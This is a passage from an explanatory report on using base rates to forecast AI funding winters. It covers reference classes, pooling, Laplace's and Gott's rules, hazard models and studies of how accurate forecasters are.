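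Freitas-Groff used the method more fully to make a starting estimate for a very different outcome, the chance that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction or take control of most resources. He gathered dozens of rates from groups such as newly evolved intelligent species, other threats of human extinction, past inventions, current AI systems and faulty products. He kept separate estimates for the first ten years, the first fifty years and the whole lifetime of such a technology, which avoids mixing rates with different time limits.

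He started by weighting the rates equally, then gave less weight to any that largely repeated another and more to those where he thought the comparison was especially good. Intelligent species got the most weight, followed by other extinction threats. He put the calculations in a public spreadsheet and invited readers to change the weights.

Even within one class, his rates depended heavily on which species counted as similar. About half of very large animal species died out soon after humans reached them. If the class contains only humans, the rate is 50%. If it contains all eight species of great ape, and the other seven caused no such extinctions, the average is about 6%. If it contains all of the about 450 primate species, the average is about 0.1%.

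The choice of average can matter just as much. High rates have a lot of influence on an ordinary (arithmetic) mean, while very low rates pull down a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root. Freitas-Groff calculated both, using odds for the geometric mean. A single rate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he first replaced zeros with the next lowest value, which is called winsorising. For extinction within fifty years, his arithmetic mean was 3.75% and his geometric mean about 0.03%. The rates in the funding example are closer together, so both means come to about 20% if 15% replaces the zero for share crashes.

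Averaging helps most when the classes have different errors, but technology classes often share cases. The dot-com bust counts as both a share crash and a case of a field's funding halving, and many of the products on Gartner's charts around 2000 were internet products. Five classes that all depend on one episode give much less evidence than five separate histories. Forecasters can also still argue over the weights, since someone who wants a higher answer can give more weight to the classes with high rates. But everyone can see the weights and work out how much they change the result.

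### Partial pooling

Statisticians often use a compromise between trusting a small group and ignoring it. Partial pooling draws each group's rate towards the overall average, and draws small groups further than large ones. In a simple version, the forecaster adds a number of imaginary cases, *m*, that recovered at the overall rate:

estimate = (recoveries + *m* × overall rate) / (cases + *m*)

One of five number-one books stayed in the top three, compared with a third of all top-three books. With *m* set to 10, the estimate for the bestselling book is (1 + 3.3) / 15, or 29%. The five observations still affect the estimate, but they no longer produce the odd result that the most popular book is much more likely to drop out than the others.

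The same method can combine AI's six downturns with the four other fields whose funding halved. Two of AI's downturns ended in recovery within ten years, and none of the other fields recovered in that time, so the overall recovery rate is two out of ten, or 20%.

| Imaginary cases added (*m*) | Estimate for AI | Estimate for the other fields |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 31% | 4% |
| 5 | 27% | 11% |
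| 20 | 23% | 17% |

Pooling avoids the absurd estimate that a field like the railways has a 0% chance of recovering within ten years because four such fields failed to. It also lets the estimate for AI differ from those for other technologies without relying entirely on AI's short and disputed record.

The value of *m* should be small if AI's chances of recovery have little to do with those of railways or solar power, and large if most fields recover at similar rates. With dozens of groups, statisticians can estimate *m* by checking whether the rates vary more than they would by chance. Two groups are far too few for that, so here the forecaster has to choose *m* by judging how similar the fields are, which is the reference-class problem again. Pooling also can't correct an error that all the groups share. If both groups leave out fields that lost their funding and vanished, the overall rate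 is too high, and pooling draws the estimates towards it.

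## How much can one or two past winters tell a forecaster?

A forecaster can also estimate the risk from the dates of AI's own winters, without using cases from railways or solar power. If AI has had two winters in about 70 years, the chance that another begins in the next five is about 16%, but two winters are compatible with a true risk anywhere from 3% to 37%. The calculation also assumes that winters arrive at a steady rate, and two cases are far too few to check that.

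### Laplace's rule and the choice of a unit

The oldest tool for estimating a probability from a few past cases is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. If something happened in S of T past trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next one at (S + 1) / (T + 2). The formula comes from treating every possible probability as equally likely before any trials, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Zabell (1989) traces the long debate over how far such a rule can justify reasoning from past cases to future ones.

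AI's first workshop took place in 1956, so the field is about 70 years old. If we treat each year as a trial and count two winters, the rule gives a 3 in 72 chance, or about 4%, that a winter begins next year. This estimates the hazard rate, which is the yearly risk that a winter begins.

Counting each year as one trial is arbitrary, though. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade is one trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is one in three. If it is ten yearly trials, the chance is 48%. For AI's two winters, yearly and ten-year trials both give about a 33% chance of another winter in the next ten years, so the choice matters little.

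The rule also tends to exaggerate the risk of events that have never happened. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* traces this to the rule's starting assumption that the event has a 50% chance of happening in the first trial. In 1956, the rule would have put the chance of an AI winter within a year at 50%.

### Deriving the chance of an onset

A continuous version avoids the choice of unit. Let λ be the hazard rate, *k* the number of winters so far, *T* the years of observation and *h* the years ahead.

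1. If λ is constant, the chance that no winter begins in *h* years is e^(−λh). At 3% a year, the chance of five years without an onset is 86%.
2. The chance of seeing exactly *k* onsets in *T* years is proportional to λ^k × e^(−λT). This is the Poisson distribution, the standard description of events that arrive at random at a steady rate.
3. Before looking at the record, the forecaster gives each possible rate a weight of λ^(−½). This weak starting assumption, or prior, is a gamma distribution with shape ½ and rate 0. In practice it counts as half a winter observed in no time at all, so the record soon outweighs it.
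4. Multiplying steps 2 and 3 gives the updated weights, λ^(k−½) × e^(−λT). This is again a gamma distribution, now with shape *k* + ½ and rate *T*, and its average is (*k* + ½) / *T*.
5. Averaging the chance in step 1 over these weights gives (*T* / (*T* + *h*))^(k+½). Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one onset:

chance of an onset = 1 − (*T* / (*T* + *h*))^(k+½)

Given two winters in 70 years, the chance of no new winter starting in the next five years is (70/75)^2.5, or 0.842, so the chance of an onset is about 16%.

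| Winters counted | Average rate per year | 95% range for the rate | Onset within five years | Onset within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% to 6.7% | 10% | 18% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.6% to 9.2% | 16% | 28% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 1.2% to 11.4% | 21% | 37% |

The usual count of AI winters is two. Haigh counts one, leaving out the 1970s. Including the fall in funding from 2021 to 2023 would make three.

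Adding a winter to the count raises the five-year chance by about six percentage points, but the uncertainty within each row is much larger. With two winters, the true rate could be as low as one every 170 years (about 0.6% a year) or as high as one every 11 years (about 9% a year). The forecast would therefore still be vague even if historians settled the dispute over the 1970s. Twenty winters in 700 years would narrow the range to 1.8–4.3% a year. Ten fields followed for 70 years each could supply that much evidence, but only if they all had the same rate.

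With so few cases, the choice of prior also visibly affects the forecast. Sevilla and Erdil derive almost the same formula but raise the fraction to the power *k* or *k* + 1, depending on whether they add an imaginary event. For one winter, those two versions give 7% and 13%, compared with 10% in the table. The difference shrinks with more data, as Sevilla and Erdil show by forecasting earthquakes of magnitude 8 or above in Chile. With three past earthquakes, their rule gave a 62% chance of another before 2030 and Laplace's rule gave 76%. With fourteen, the two rules gave 56% and 60%.

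A field already in a winter cannot enter one, so winter years should not count as years at risk. Excluding the usual two winters, which lasted six years each, leaves 58 years and raises the five-year chance of a new winter from 16% to 19%. Excluding Haigh's single winter, which lasted about two decades, leaves 50 years and raises the chance from 10% to 13%.

### How long the next one would last

The same method works for the length of a winter if the event is the winter's end. Suppose *n* past winters have ended and their lengths add up to *D* years. The chance that a new one lasts longer than *t* years is then (*D* / (*D* + *t*))^(n+½).

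| Past winters | Longer than 5 years | Longer than 10 years | Longer than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of six years each | 42% | 22% | 9% |
| One of 20 years | 72% | 54% | 35% |

Judging by Haigh's history, another winter is less likely to begin than the usual history suggests, but much more likely to last if it does. With the years at risk corrected, the chance that a winter begins within five years and then lasts more than ten is about 7% on his history and 4% on the usual one.

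However, a constant rate of ending is a poor model of how long winters last. With two six-year winters, the formula gives a new winter an 18% chance of ending within its first year, but a fall in funding that lasts only a few months would not usually be called a winter. If we assume that every winter lasts at least two years and apply the constant rate only after that, the chance that a winter lasts more than ten years in total becomes 18% on the usual history and 58% on Haigh's.

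### Gott's rule

A forecaster can even ignore past winters and use only how long the present state has lasted. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a rule for this in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Something that has lasted *s* years has a chance of *s* / (*s* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more years.

If a visitor arrives at a random moment in a thing's life, the share of that life already past is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A thing that is *s* years old will last at least *t* more years only if that share is at most *s* / (*s* + *t*), and the probability of that is also *s* / (*s* + *t*). Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* how Gott thought of this at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. Gott gave the wall a 50% chance of standing for another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell 20 years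 later.

Gott's rule predicts with 95% confidence that something will continue for between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, tested it on 313 world leaders who held office on the day his first paper appeared. Of the 312 whose cases were settled, 295 fell within those limits, close to the predicted 95%. But the range is very wide for AI, whose last generally accepted winter ended around 1993. The rule gives the present spell without one between ten months and 1,287 more years.

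The rule's probabilities for AI depend on the starting year. If we count from 1993, 33 years ago, the chance that a winter begins within five years is 13%. Starting instead in about 2012, when attendance at AI conferences had recovered, raises the chance to 26%. The boom that followed ChatGPT's release is about four years old, so under the rule it has a 56% chance of ending within five years, though a boom can end without a winter.

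The timing of the question is also not random, because people ask about AI winters when shares drop or when spending looks extravagant, as in November 2026. Gott himself would not use his rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests were invited to see its beginning.

Caves, a physicist, raised a deeper objection to the rule in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). Half the dogs in a random group are in the first half of their lives, but a dog known to be ten doesn't necessarily have an even chance of reaching twenty, because its chance depends on how long dogs usually live. Caves showed that Gott's formula is correct for a known age only if the chance of each total lifetime falls with the square of its length, which means there is no typical lifespan. In 1999 he offered Gott $1,000 bets, at two to one in Gott's favour, that each of six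 dogs over ten years old would die before doubling its age. Gott replied that he did not bet, and that the rule was for a dog picked at random. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

Technology funding has time scales too. Venture funds usually last ten years, and ARPA planned its speech research in five-year programmes. Gott accepts that such knowledge can improve a forecast. In May 1993 his rule predicted that Bill Clinton would be president for another 3 to 4,953 days. Adding the constitution's limits and the records of earlier presidents narrowed the range to 226 to 2,796 days, and Clinton left office after 2,795.

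Gott's rule also adds no independent support to the onset calculation, because it uses the same formula. It restarts the clock after the last winter, counts no winters since then, and adds one imaginary winter instead of half of one. Any agreement between the two methods therefore comes mostly from the shared formula.

### Does the risk stay the same?

Every calculation so far assumes that a field is no more likely to enter a winter after 30 good years than after three. But people's risk of death rises with age. *Will the Economic Recovery Die of Old Age?* (Rudebusch 2016) reports that a man of 50 has a 0.5% chance of dying within a year and a man of 90 has a 17% chance. Rudebusch applied the same statistical methods to economic expansions in the United States. Before the Second World War, expansions became more likely to end as they grew older. After the war, age made little difference,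 and an expansion had about a 2% chance of ending in any month. He credits the change mostly to the government starting to fight recessions actively, which suggests that a new kind of funder could change the pattern of technology winters too.

A dozen cases are weak evidence that an expansion's risk of ending stays constant as it ages. *Duration dependence, monetary policy asymmetries, and the business cycle* (Berge and Pfajfar, 2019) uses a measure that equals 1 if this risk is constant and exceeds 1 if it rises with age. The estimate for 11 national expansions since World War II was 1.54, but the margin of error ran from about 0.7 to 2.4, so the risk could have been falling, flat or rising steeply.

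They then dated expansions and slumps separately for each of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., which gave them 247 completed expansions from 1976 to 2015. The estimate rose to 1.34, with a margin of about 0.16 either way, so the risk clearly rises with age. The effect is modest, since an expansion of 120 months had a 4.4% chance of ending in the next month, against 3.2% for one of 42 months. The original eleven cases were too few to show this effect, and AI has had far fewer.

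### Prone to winters, changed by them, or neither

AI's past winters may be a sign that the field often disappoints people because its goals invite large promises. Linden and Fenn took this view when they called AI a "phoenix" technology. Alternatively, a past winter may itself have changed the odds of another, either raising them by driving away students and damaging the field's reputation, or lowering them by teaching funders to ask for results sooner. Or the old winters may be almost useless for prediction now, because large companies have replaced public agencies as the main source of funding.

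Economists face the same puzzle with unemployment, since people who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again. Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) illustrates the possible explanations with urns. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and puts it back, and a red ball means an event such as unemployment happens.

| Urns | What a past red ball tells an observer | The same idea for technology winters |
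|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same mix, which never changes | Nothing new about that person | All fields share one fixed risk |
| People have different mixes, which never change | That this person's urn probably holds more red | Some fields are prone to winters |
| Everyone starts with the same mix, and each red draw adds more red balls | That the draw itself raised the risk | One winter helps to cause the next |
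| Everyone starts with the same mix, and chance replaces some balls after every draw | Something, but less as time passes | Funders and methods gradually change |

Two winters in one field could come from any of these urns. A single field's history could help show whether the rate changed after each winter, but only if it included many winters. Even then, a change in the rate might be due to something else that changed at the same time.

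The fourth urn is a reason to give old evidence less weight. Suppose the weight of each winter and each quiet year halves every 20 years. The chance of another winter within five years, estimated from the two winters usually counted, then drops only from 16% to 15%, because the quiet years lose weight too. But the range for the yearly rate widens from 0.6%–9.2% to roughly 0.1%–13%. The 20-year half-life is a guess, and AI's record is too short to estimate a better one.

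Data on many fields could separate these explanations, but pooling the fields carelessly would mislead. In an invented set of 200 fields, 100 have a 1% risk of a winter each year and 100 have a 4% risk, and no winter affects any later one. Over 25 years, about 85 of the fields have a winter, and 53% of those have another in the next 25 years. Of the other 115 fields, only 35% have one in that second period. The rates differ because the first group contains more of the high-risk fields, but the pooled data make it look as if winters cause winters.

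Heckman addresses this problem by letting each person have a separate underlying risk and then testing whether an event changes it. For technologies, this means comparing each field's rate before and after a winter with the rate in similar fields that had none at the time. If many fields' rates shift in the same years, the cause is probably a change in wider conditions. In a study of married women's employment, Heckman found that past work made later work more likely for those beyond childbearing age, even after allowing for individual differences. Methods that handled those differences badly had greatly exaggerated the effect.

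In Berge and Pfajfar's state data, expansions tended to last longer when unemployment had risen more in the preceding recession. Each extra percentage point lowered the risk of the expansion ending by about 20%. If technology funding worked the same way, a deep winter would tend to delay the next one. Nobody has a comparable dataset for technologies, which would have to include fields that never had a winter.

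### A simulated winter

In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) argue that winters recur, using a mathematical model in which booms produce busts without any outside shock. The model follows a network of related technologies, each with four quantities that change over time. The basic version has ten technologies, each linked to five others.

| Quantity | What raises it | What lowers it |
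|---|---|---|
| Supply | Investment | Decay at a fixed rate |
| Demand | Natural recovery towards the size of the market | Supply that satisfies it |
| Investment | Sales, which depend on supply times demand | Decay at a fixed rate |
| Size of the market | High demand for linked technologies | Nothing |

The outcome depends on two settings, how strongly sales attract investment and how quickly growth in one technology enlarges the market for its neighbours, which is called diffusion. When both are low, the market settles down after an early overshoot. Raising diffusion fivefold while leaving the investment setting unchanged produces irregular booms and busts that generally grow larger until demand falls to zero. Networks in which a few technologies have most of the links become unstable sooner.

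If something like this happens in real markets, a constant hazard rate is the wrong assumption, because the risk depends on how aggressively investors are investing. Greenwood and colleagues' finding that crashes are more common after steeper rises in share prices suggests the same. The model is therefore a reason to take recurrence seriously, but it is weak evidence that AI is heading for a winter.

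Roman and Bertolotti chose the model's settings to illustrate typical behaviour rather than estimating them from data on AI. Every technology in the model has the same settings, and a market can never shrink, which helps each bust lead to another boom. They compare the model with the AI winter of the 1980s only in words.

Their closest match is with sales of NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that people trade online, and they judge the match by the general look of the curves. The sales data stop in April 2021, before the NFT market collapsed in 2022, so they cannot confirm the simulation's final collapse. AI's history also fits that ending poorly, since the field recovered from its winters.

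Roman and Bertolotti call the model "not predictive in a temporal sense". Two runs whose starting demand differs by only 0.01 soon diverge, so even a correct version could not predict the timing of a bust far in advance. The model could still help rank technologies by their risk of a bust. To test that, researchers would have to estimate the investment and diffusion settings for many technologies during their booms, then check whether those in the model's unstable region went bust more often.

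## Do forecasts that start from base rates turn out more accurate?

In tests on building costs, film revenues, conflicts and world politics, forecasters who start from base rates have usually been more accurate than those who don't. The gains are often modest, and they are hard to separate from the effects of other good habits that forecasters who use base rates tend to have. None of these tests covered technology winters, which take much longer to unfold than most of the events tested.

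### The textbook that took eight more years

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) blames the inside view for overly optimistic forecasts. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo says the name "outside view" was a mistake because people assume it means asking an outsider. He and Kahneman meant using statistics, which insiders can do too.

*Beware the 'inside view'* describes the best-known example, a failure of Kahneman's own. In the 1970s Kahneman led a team writing a textbook on decision making for Israeli schools. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how much longer the book would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox thought about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He rated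 Kahneman's team slightly below average.

Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate, but he had not connected it with the current project. The team carried on and finished eight years later, by which time the education ministry had lost interest. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's answer a fluke that proves nothing about the method. He recommends using the record of similar cases as a baseline and adjusting it for what is known about the specific case.

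### Investors, films and border disputes

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, ran two tests of whether starting from base rates improves forecasts. In a study of private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies to sell later, a reference class of many deals worked better than a few deals the investor knew well.

McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise in which a private-equity group forecast the return on one of its investments step by step. The median forecast was about 50%, though the article doesn't specify whether that was per year or over the life of the deal. The group then compared the investment with similar ones and found that its forecast was more than double their return. The article presents this as a gain in accuracy without reporting what the investment earned, so the exercise shows only that the two estimates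 differed.

The other test was on film revenues. According to Lovallo in the McKinsey interview, the researchers chose 40 earlier films by genre, actors and story line. Volunteers saw only a poster and a short description of a new film, and rated how similar it was to each of the 40. Adding these ratings to ordinary data such as the budget reduced the average error to 25%. A studio head told Lovallo that his own forecasts were off by 100%, but in his example a film expected to make $100 million makes $50 million or $150 million, an error of 50% of the forecast. Lovallo and colleagues found that their method also beat ordinary statistical models, which are a fairer comparison.

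A forecaster who rates how similar each past case is to the new one doesn't have to decide whether to include or exclude it. Suppose three old films made $100 million, $60 million and $20 million, and their similarity to a new one is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The plain average is $60 million, but weighting each film by its similarity gives (90 + 30 + 2) / 1.5, or about $81 million. One doubtful rating hardly matters among 40 films, but it could change the whole forecast when the only cases are the five fields whose funding halved.

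The studio head said he normally compared a new film with one other, or at most two. Lovallo offered to forecast his next films and charge nothing if the forecasts didn't help. The studio head refused, because he did not want evidence that he should have chosen differently.

There have been few technology winters, so the most relevant experiment may be one in which forecasters made careful use of a handful of analogies. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts, including a disguised border dispute between Iraq and Syria in the 1970s. Experts using the structured method listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar they were and noted how each had ended. An administrator then worked out the forecast from their answers, so the experts couldn't ignore an analogy they disliked.

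| Who made the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Students, unaided | 29% |
| Experts, unaided | 32% |
| Experts, structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

The figures for chance and students come from INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. Expertise alone barely improved accuracy, while the procedure raised it by 14 percentage points. The 60% is harder to interpret, because experts who could name two good analogies and had lived through one of them may have known more. Eight conflicts are also a small sample, regardless of the number of experts.

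### Reference-class forecasting for building projects

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a standard procedure for large construction projects, which often cost far more than planned. Research summarised by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, puts the average overrun at 40% for railways, 96% for dams and 157% for the Olympic Games. The procedure has three steps:

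1. Choose a class of finished projects that is large enough for statistics but still similar to the new one.
2. Work out how far each of them went over its estimate.
3. Decide where the new project belongs in that range and raise its budget accordingly.

Suppose ten past railways overran their budgets by 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 105%. The average overrun is 40%, so the most sensible forecast for a new line estimated at £100 million is about £140 million. A government that wants an 80% chance of staying within budget would need to set aside £160 million, because eight of the ten overran by 60% or less.

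In 2003, Britain made forecasting from base rates compulsory for large public projects. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that the average overrun then fell from 38% to 5%. British projects also beat their target for finishing within budget by 12%, while comparable American projects, planned without the method, fell short by 17%. The study covers 107 projects and, unlike most research on the method, uses forecasts that people made before they knew the outcome.

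The comparison over time is weaker than it looks. British departments had thrown away the older records, so the 38% comes from an earlier Treasury review of large public purchases in general, while Park studied transport. Some of the improvement also comes from the adjustment itself. If planners keep making the same estimates and the government adds 38% to each, the average overrun drops to zero, which is useful to a finance ministry even if nobody has become better at telling which projects will be expensive.

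A larger budget can also raise the final cost, since people tend to spend the money available. Planners who know that someone will correct their figures may make them even more optimistic. Some planners also understate costs on purpose to get a project approved. Flyvbjerg thought his method would do little against that, but Kahneman told Park that it would help as long as an independent agency did the checking, because the method ignores the planners' story and relies on past results. The British figures support Kahneman's view, though we can't tell from them how many planners had been understating costs on purpose.

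Most of the other tests that Cantarelli and colleagues review are also favourable. Bayram and Al-Jibouri applied the method to 420 finished building projects in Turkey, and its forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the original estimates. In another study, they found it the most accurate method early in a project, but statistical models did better once the design was complete. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four reference classes, from all construction projects down to the finishing of offices, and beat two standard methods, but on only one project.

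The Turkish finding about timing probably applies well beyond construction. A base rate is most useful when a forecaster knows little about the specific case, as in the first year of a funding downturn.

Some results are unfavourable. Fridgeirsson found no clear reason to adopt the method for transport projects in Iceland, where existing estimates were already fairly accurate. Themsen's (2019) study of a large public project, *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, is subtitled "The inaccuracy of reference class forecasting". One bad result can't refute a probabilistic method, since a budget with an 80% chance of being enough will fall short one time in five. Organisations also tend to adapt their estimating methods to their own circumstances, as Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010) note in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?*, so a failure may be due to the local version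 rather than the original method.

Peter Love and other critics go further. They think complexity and uncertainty explain overruns better than optimism does, and they point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. Adding a standard correction for optimism to a pessimistic estimate makes it worse. Cantarelli and colleagues consider the cause of overruns far from settled. A base rate can correct a persistent error whatever its cause, so the cause matters to a forecaster mainly if the error changes direction. That could happen when people who were too hopeful during a boom become too gloomy in the slump.

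### Tournaments and the Brier score

The largest experiments come from forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency, IARPA, began to sponsor in the early 2010s. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date. The organisers marked them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability of each possible outcome and what happened. The outcome that occurs counts as 1 and the others as 0. Someone who gives a winter a 20% chance, and therefore gives "no winter" 80%, would score:

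- no winter: (0.2 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.08
- winter: (0.2 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)² = 1.28

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions gives a score of 0.5. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Over many questions, people do best by stating what they believe.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of tournaments, from 2011 to 2015, with 100 to 150 questions a year. The researchers randomly assigned people either to no training or to a course of less than an hour. The course taught people to use comparison classes (another name for reference classes), average several estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. Later versions added lessons on politics.

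| Year | Untrained people | Trained people | Untrained score | Trained score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

That is a good result for an hour's work. However, the researchers counted only people who answered more than 30 questions. In the first year, the groups started at about the same size, but noticeably fewer trained people answered that many. If the course led less committed people to drop out, the trained group would have looked better even if the lessons were useless. Dropouts probably don't explain the whole difference, because among the second year's newcomers the groups were similar in size (46 untrained and 52 trained) and the trained people still did 10% better. With so few people, though, that gap could be due to chance.

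### Was it the base rates?

The clearest evidence on this comes from the first year, and it doesn't favour base rates. A third group of 113 people took a different course, on questioning assumptions and imagining best and worst cases, which did not teach comparison classes. They improved by 11%, slightly more than those who learned about base rates. Either both courses work about equally well, or any short course that makes people think carefully would have a similar effect. The organisers merged the two courses from the second year, which ended the comparison.

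In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Forecasts had an average score of 0.17 when the explanation was marked "comparison classes" (580 explanations), much better than the 0.37 when no box was ticked. Comparison classes were the only principle with a statistically clear link to better forecasts. Forecasts that used post-mortems of past forecasts scored worst, at 1.04, probably because people hold post-mortems after a mistake.

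But those 580 were less than a tenth of the trained group's 6,714 explanations. Without them, the trained forecasters would still have averaged about 0.43, against 0.49 for the untrained. By this estimate, about three-quarters of the gap came from forecasts for which people didn't report using a comparison class. Forecasters also chose when to tick the box, so the better ones may have ticked it more often.

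The boxes forecasters tick are a poor record of how they think, and Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, call this evidence "far from decisive". They studied forecasters' written explanations instead. In 2019, forecasters were asked whether North Korea would soon launch a medium-range missile. One wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last such launch had been in 2017, which can be turned into a rough base rate. The researchers trained software on 200 explanations to detect the second kind of reasoning from words such as "average", "past" and "year".

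| | 2019 tournament | 2011–2015 tournaments |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 485 | 1,948, counting each person once per year |
| Forecasts with written reasons | 27,507 | 69,263 |
| Correlation of accuracy with comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Correlation of accuracy with weighing opposing views | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Correlation of accuracy with length, 2019 only | 0.12 | |

A correlation of 0.18 means the use of comparison classes accounts for about 3% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters, and 0.32 means about 10%. The higher figure comes from data that mix ordinary volunteers with "superforecasters", the top performers of earlier years, who worked in teams and were better for several reasons at once. The software's ratings agreed only moderately with those of human readers, and longer explanations tended to get higher ratings, although the use of comparison classes predicted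 accuracy better than length did in both datasets.

Weighing opposing arguments predicted accuracy about as well as using comparison classes did. Good forecasters seem to do both, and we can't tell from a correlation which habit helps, or whether something else, such as intelligence, explains both. The training experiment assigned people at random, but no group learned only about comparison classes, so it doesn't settle the question. Chang and colleagues recommend testing each principle separately, and explain that they designed the course to win the tournament rather than to find out which part worked.

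There is therefore good evidence that training improves accuracy, but only suggestive evidence that the use of base rates explains the improvement. The studies of films and building projects support base rates more directly, because the researchers changed the forecasting method itself rather than a whole set of habits.

### From months to decades

Questions in the 2019 tournament stayed open for 97 days on average. Only 15 of the 399 were about technology, and one of those asked whether two Italian telecommunications companies would soon announce a deal. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues point out that research on tournaments has focused on accuracy and has not fully accounted for time. A winter can take ten years to develop and has few precedents, unlike the typical tournament question.

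The other tests each come closer to forecasting a technology's funding in one respect. Large building projects take years, though a planner can consult hundreds of finished ones. Green and Armstrong's experts had only a few analogies, but they were predicting a single decision in a dispute. None of the tests combines a long wait for the outcome with few past cases.

It would also take many winters to show which forecaster is better. Suppose the true chance of a winter in a given decade is 20%. Someone who always says 20% will average a Brier score of 0.32, and someone who always says 5% a worse 0.365. But the second forecaster scores better whenever no winter comes, which is four times out of five. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence takes more than 100 independent forecasts, and AI has existed for only seven decades.

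Records of long-range forecasts are scarce. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, looked for forecasts of ten years or more for his study *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and concluded that past exercises offered little to learn from. Most forecasts were too vague to score, few included probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare them with. The missing baselines matter most here, because without them nobody can tell whether a forecaster did better than a base rate would have.

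*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses better data, the probabilities experts gave in 1988 and 1997 for events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So foresight over decades is possible on some subjects. However, the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and seldom, which makes the past an unusually good guide, whereas technology funding can double or halve in two years.

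*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared past forecasts with what later happened and found that only two features clearly affected accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Many quantitative methods extend a trend without using a reference class, so these findings support quantitative forecasting in general more than base rates in particular.

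Forecasts that start from a sensible base rate can still be too optimistic over such periods. In 1990, the Office of Technology Assessment based its forecast for superconductors on the record of older materials. The forecast was more cautious than American companies' plans but still proved optimistic.

Base rates can also make a forecaster too slow to expect change. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists about the coming years, including how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both forecasts were far too low, and the superforecasters, who had the best record on world politics, did worse. The question concerned AI's abilities, not its funding, so the result is little direct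 evidence about winters. But it shows that skill on three-month political questions may not carry over to a technology that is changing quickly.

In October 2025 the same institute reported that superforecasters still outperformed the best language models on ForecastBench, its forecasting test, but that the models were on course to catch up in about a year. Even then, the evidence of the models' accuracy would come mostly from questions that resolve within months.

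Researchers could test this directly on technology winters without waiting decades. They could take the funding records of more than 100 fields, cut each one off where funding had halved, and disguise the names and dates, as Green and Armstrong disguised their border dispute. All the forecasters would estimate the chance of recovery within ten years, but only half would see the recovery rate for other fields. The disguise matters because most people know how the dot-com bust ended, and a language model may have been trained on accounts of all the other downturns. The main obstacle is the lack of such records.

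## Can a pause be told from lasting stagnation while it is happening?

A base rate gives every field in a slump the same chance of recovery. To do better, a forecaster needs signs that are visible during the slump and distinguish fields that will recover from those that won't. Past recoveries suggest five such signs, but each has been wrong in at least one field. In 2012 Schmoch and Thielmann used several of them to forecast that nanotechnology patents would pause briefly and then rise steeply again. Most of the evidence since then points to a long plateau or a decline, though some of the work may have continued under other names.

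### Five possible signs

Research that continues while funding falls may be a good sign, because it preserves skills and solves problems before investors return. Gene therapy fits this pattern, since after 1999 researchers started only slightly fewer trials than before and made the viruses that deliver genes safer. High-temperature superconductors don't fit, because production of superconducting tape soared after a long collapse in basic research, though engineers had kept working on the tape.

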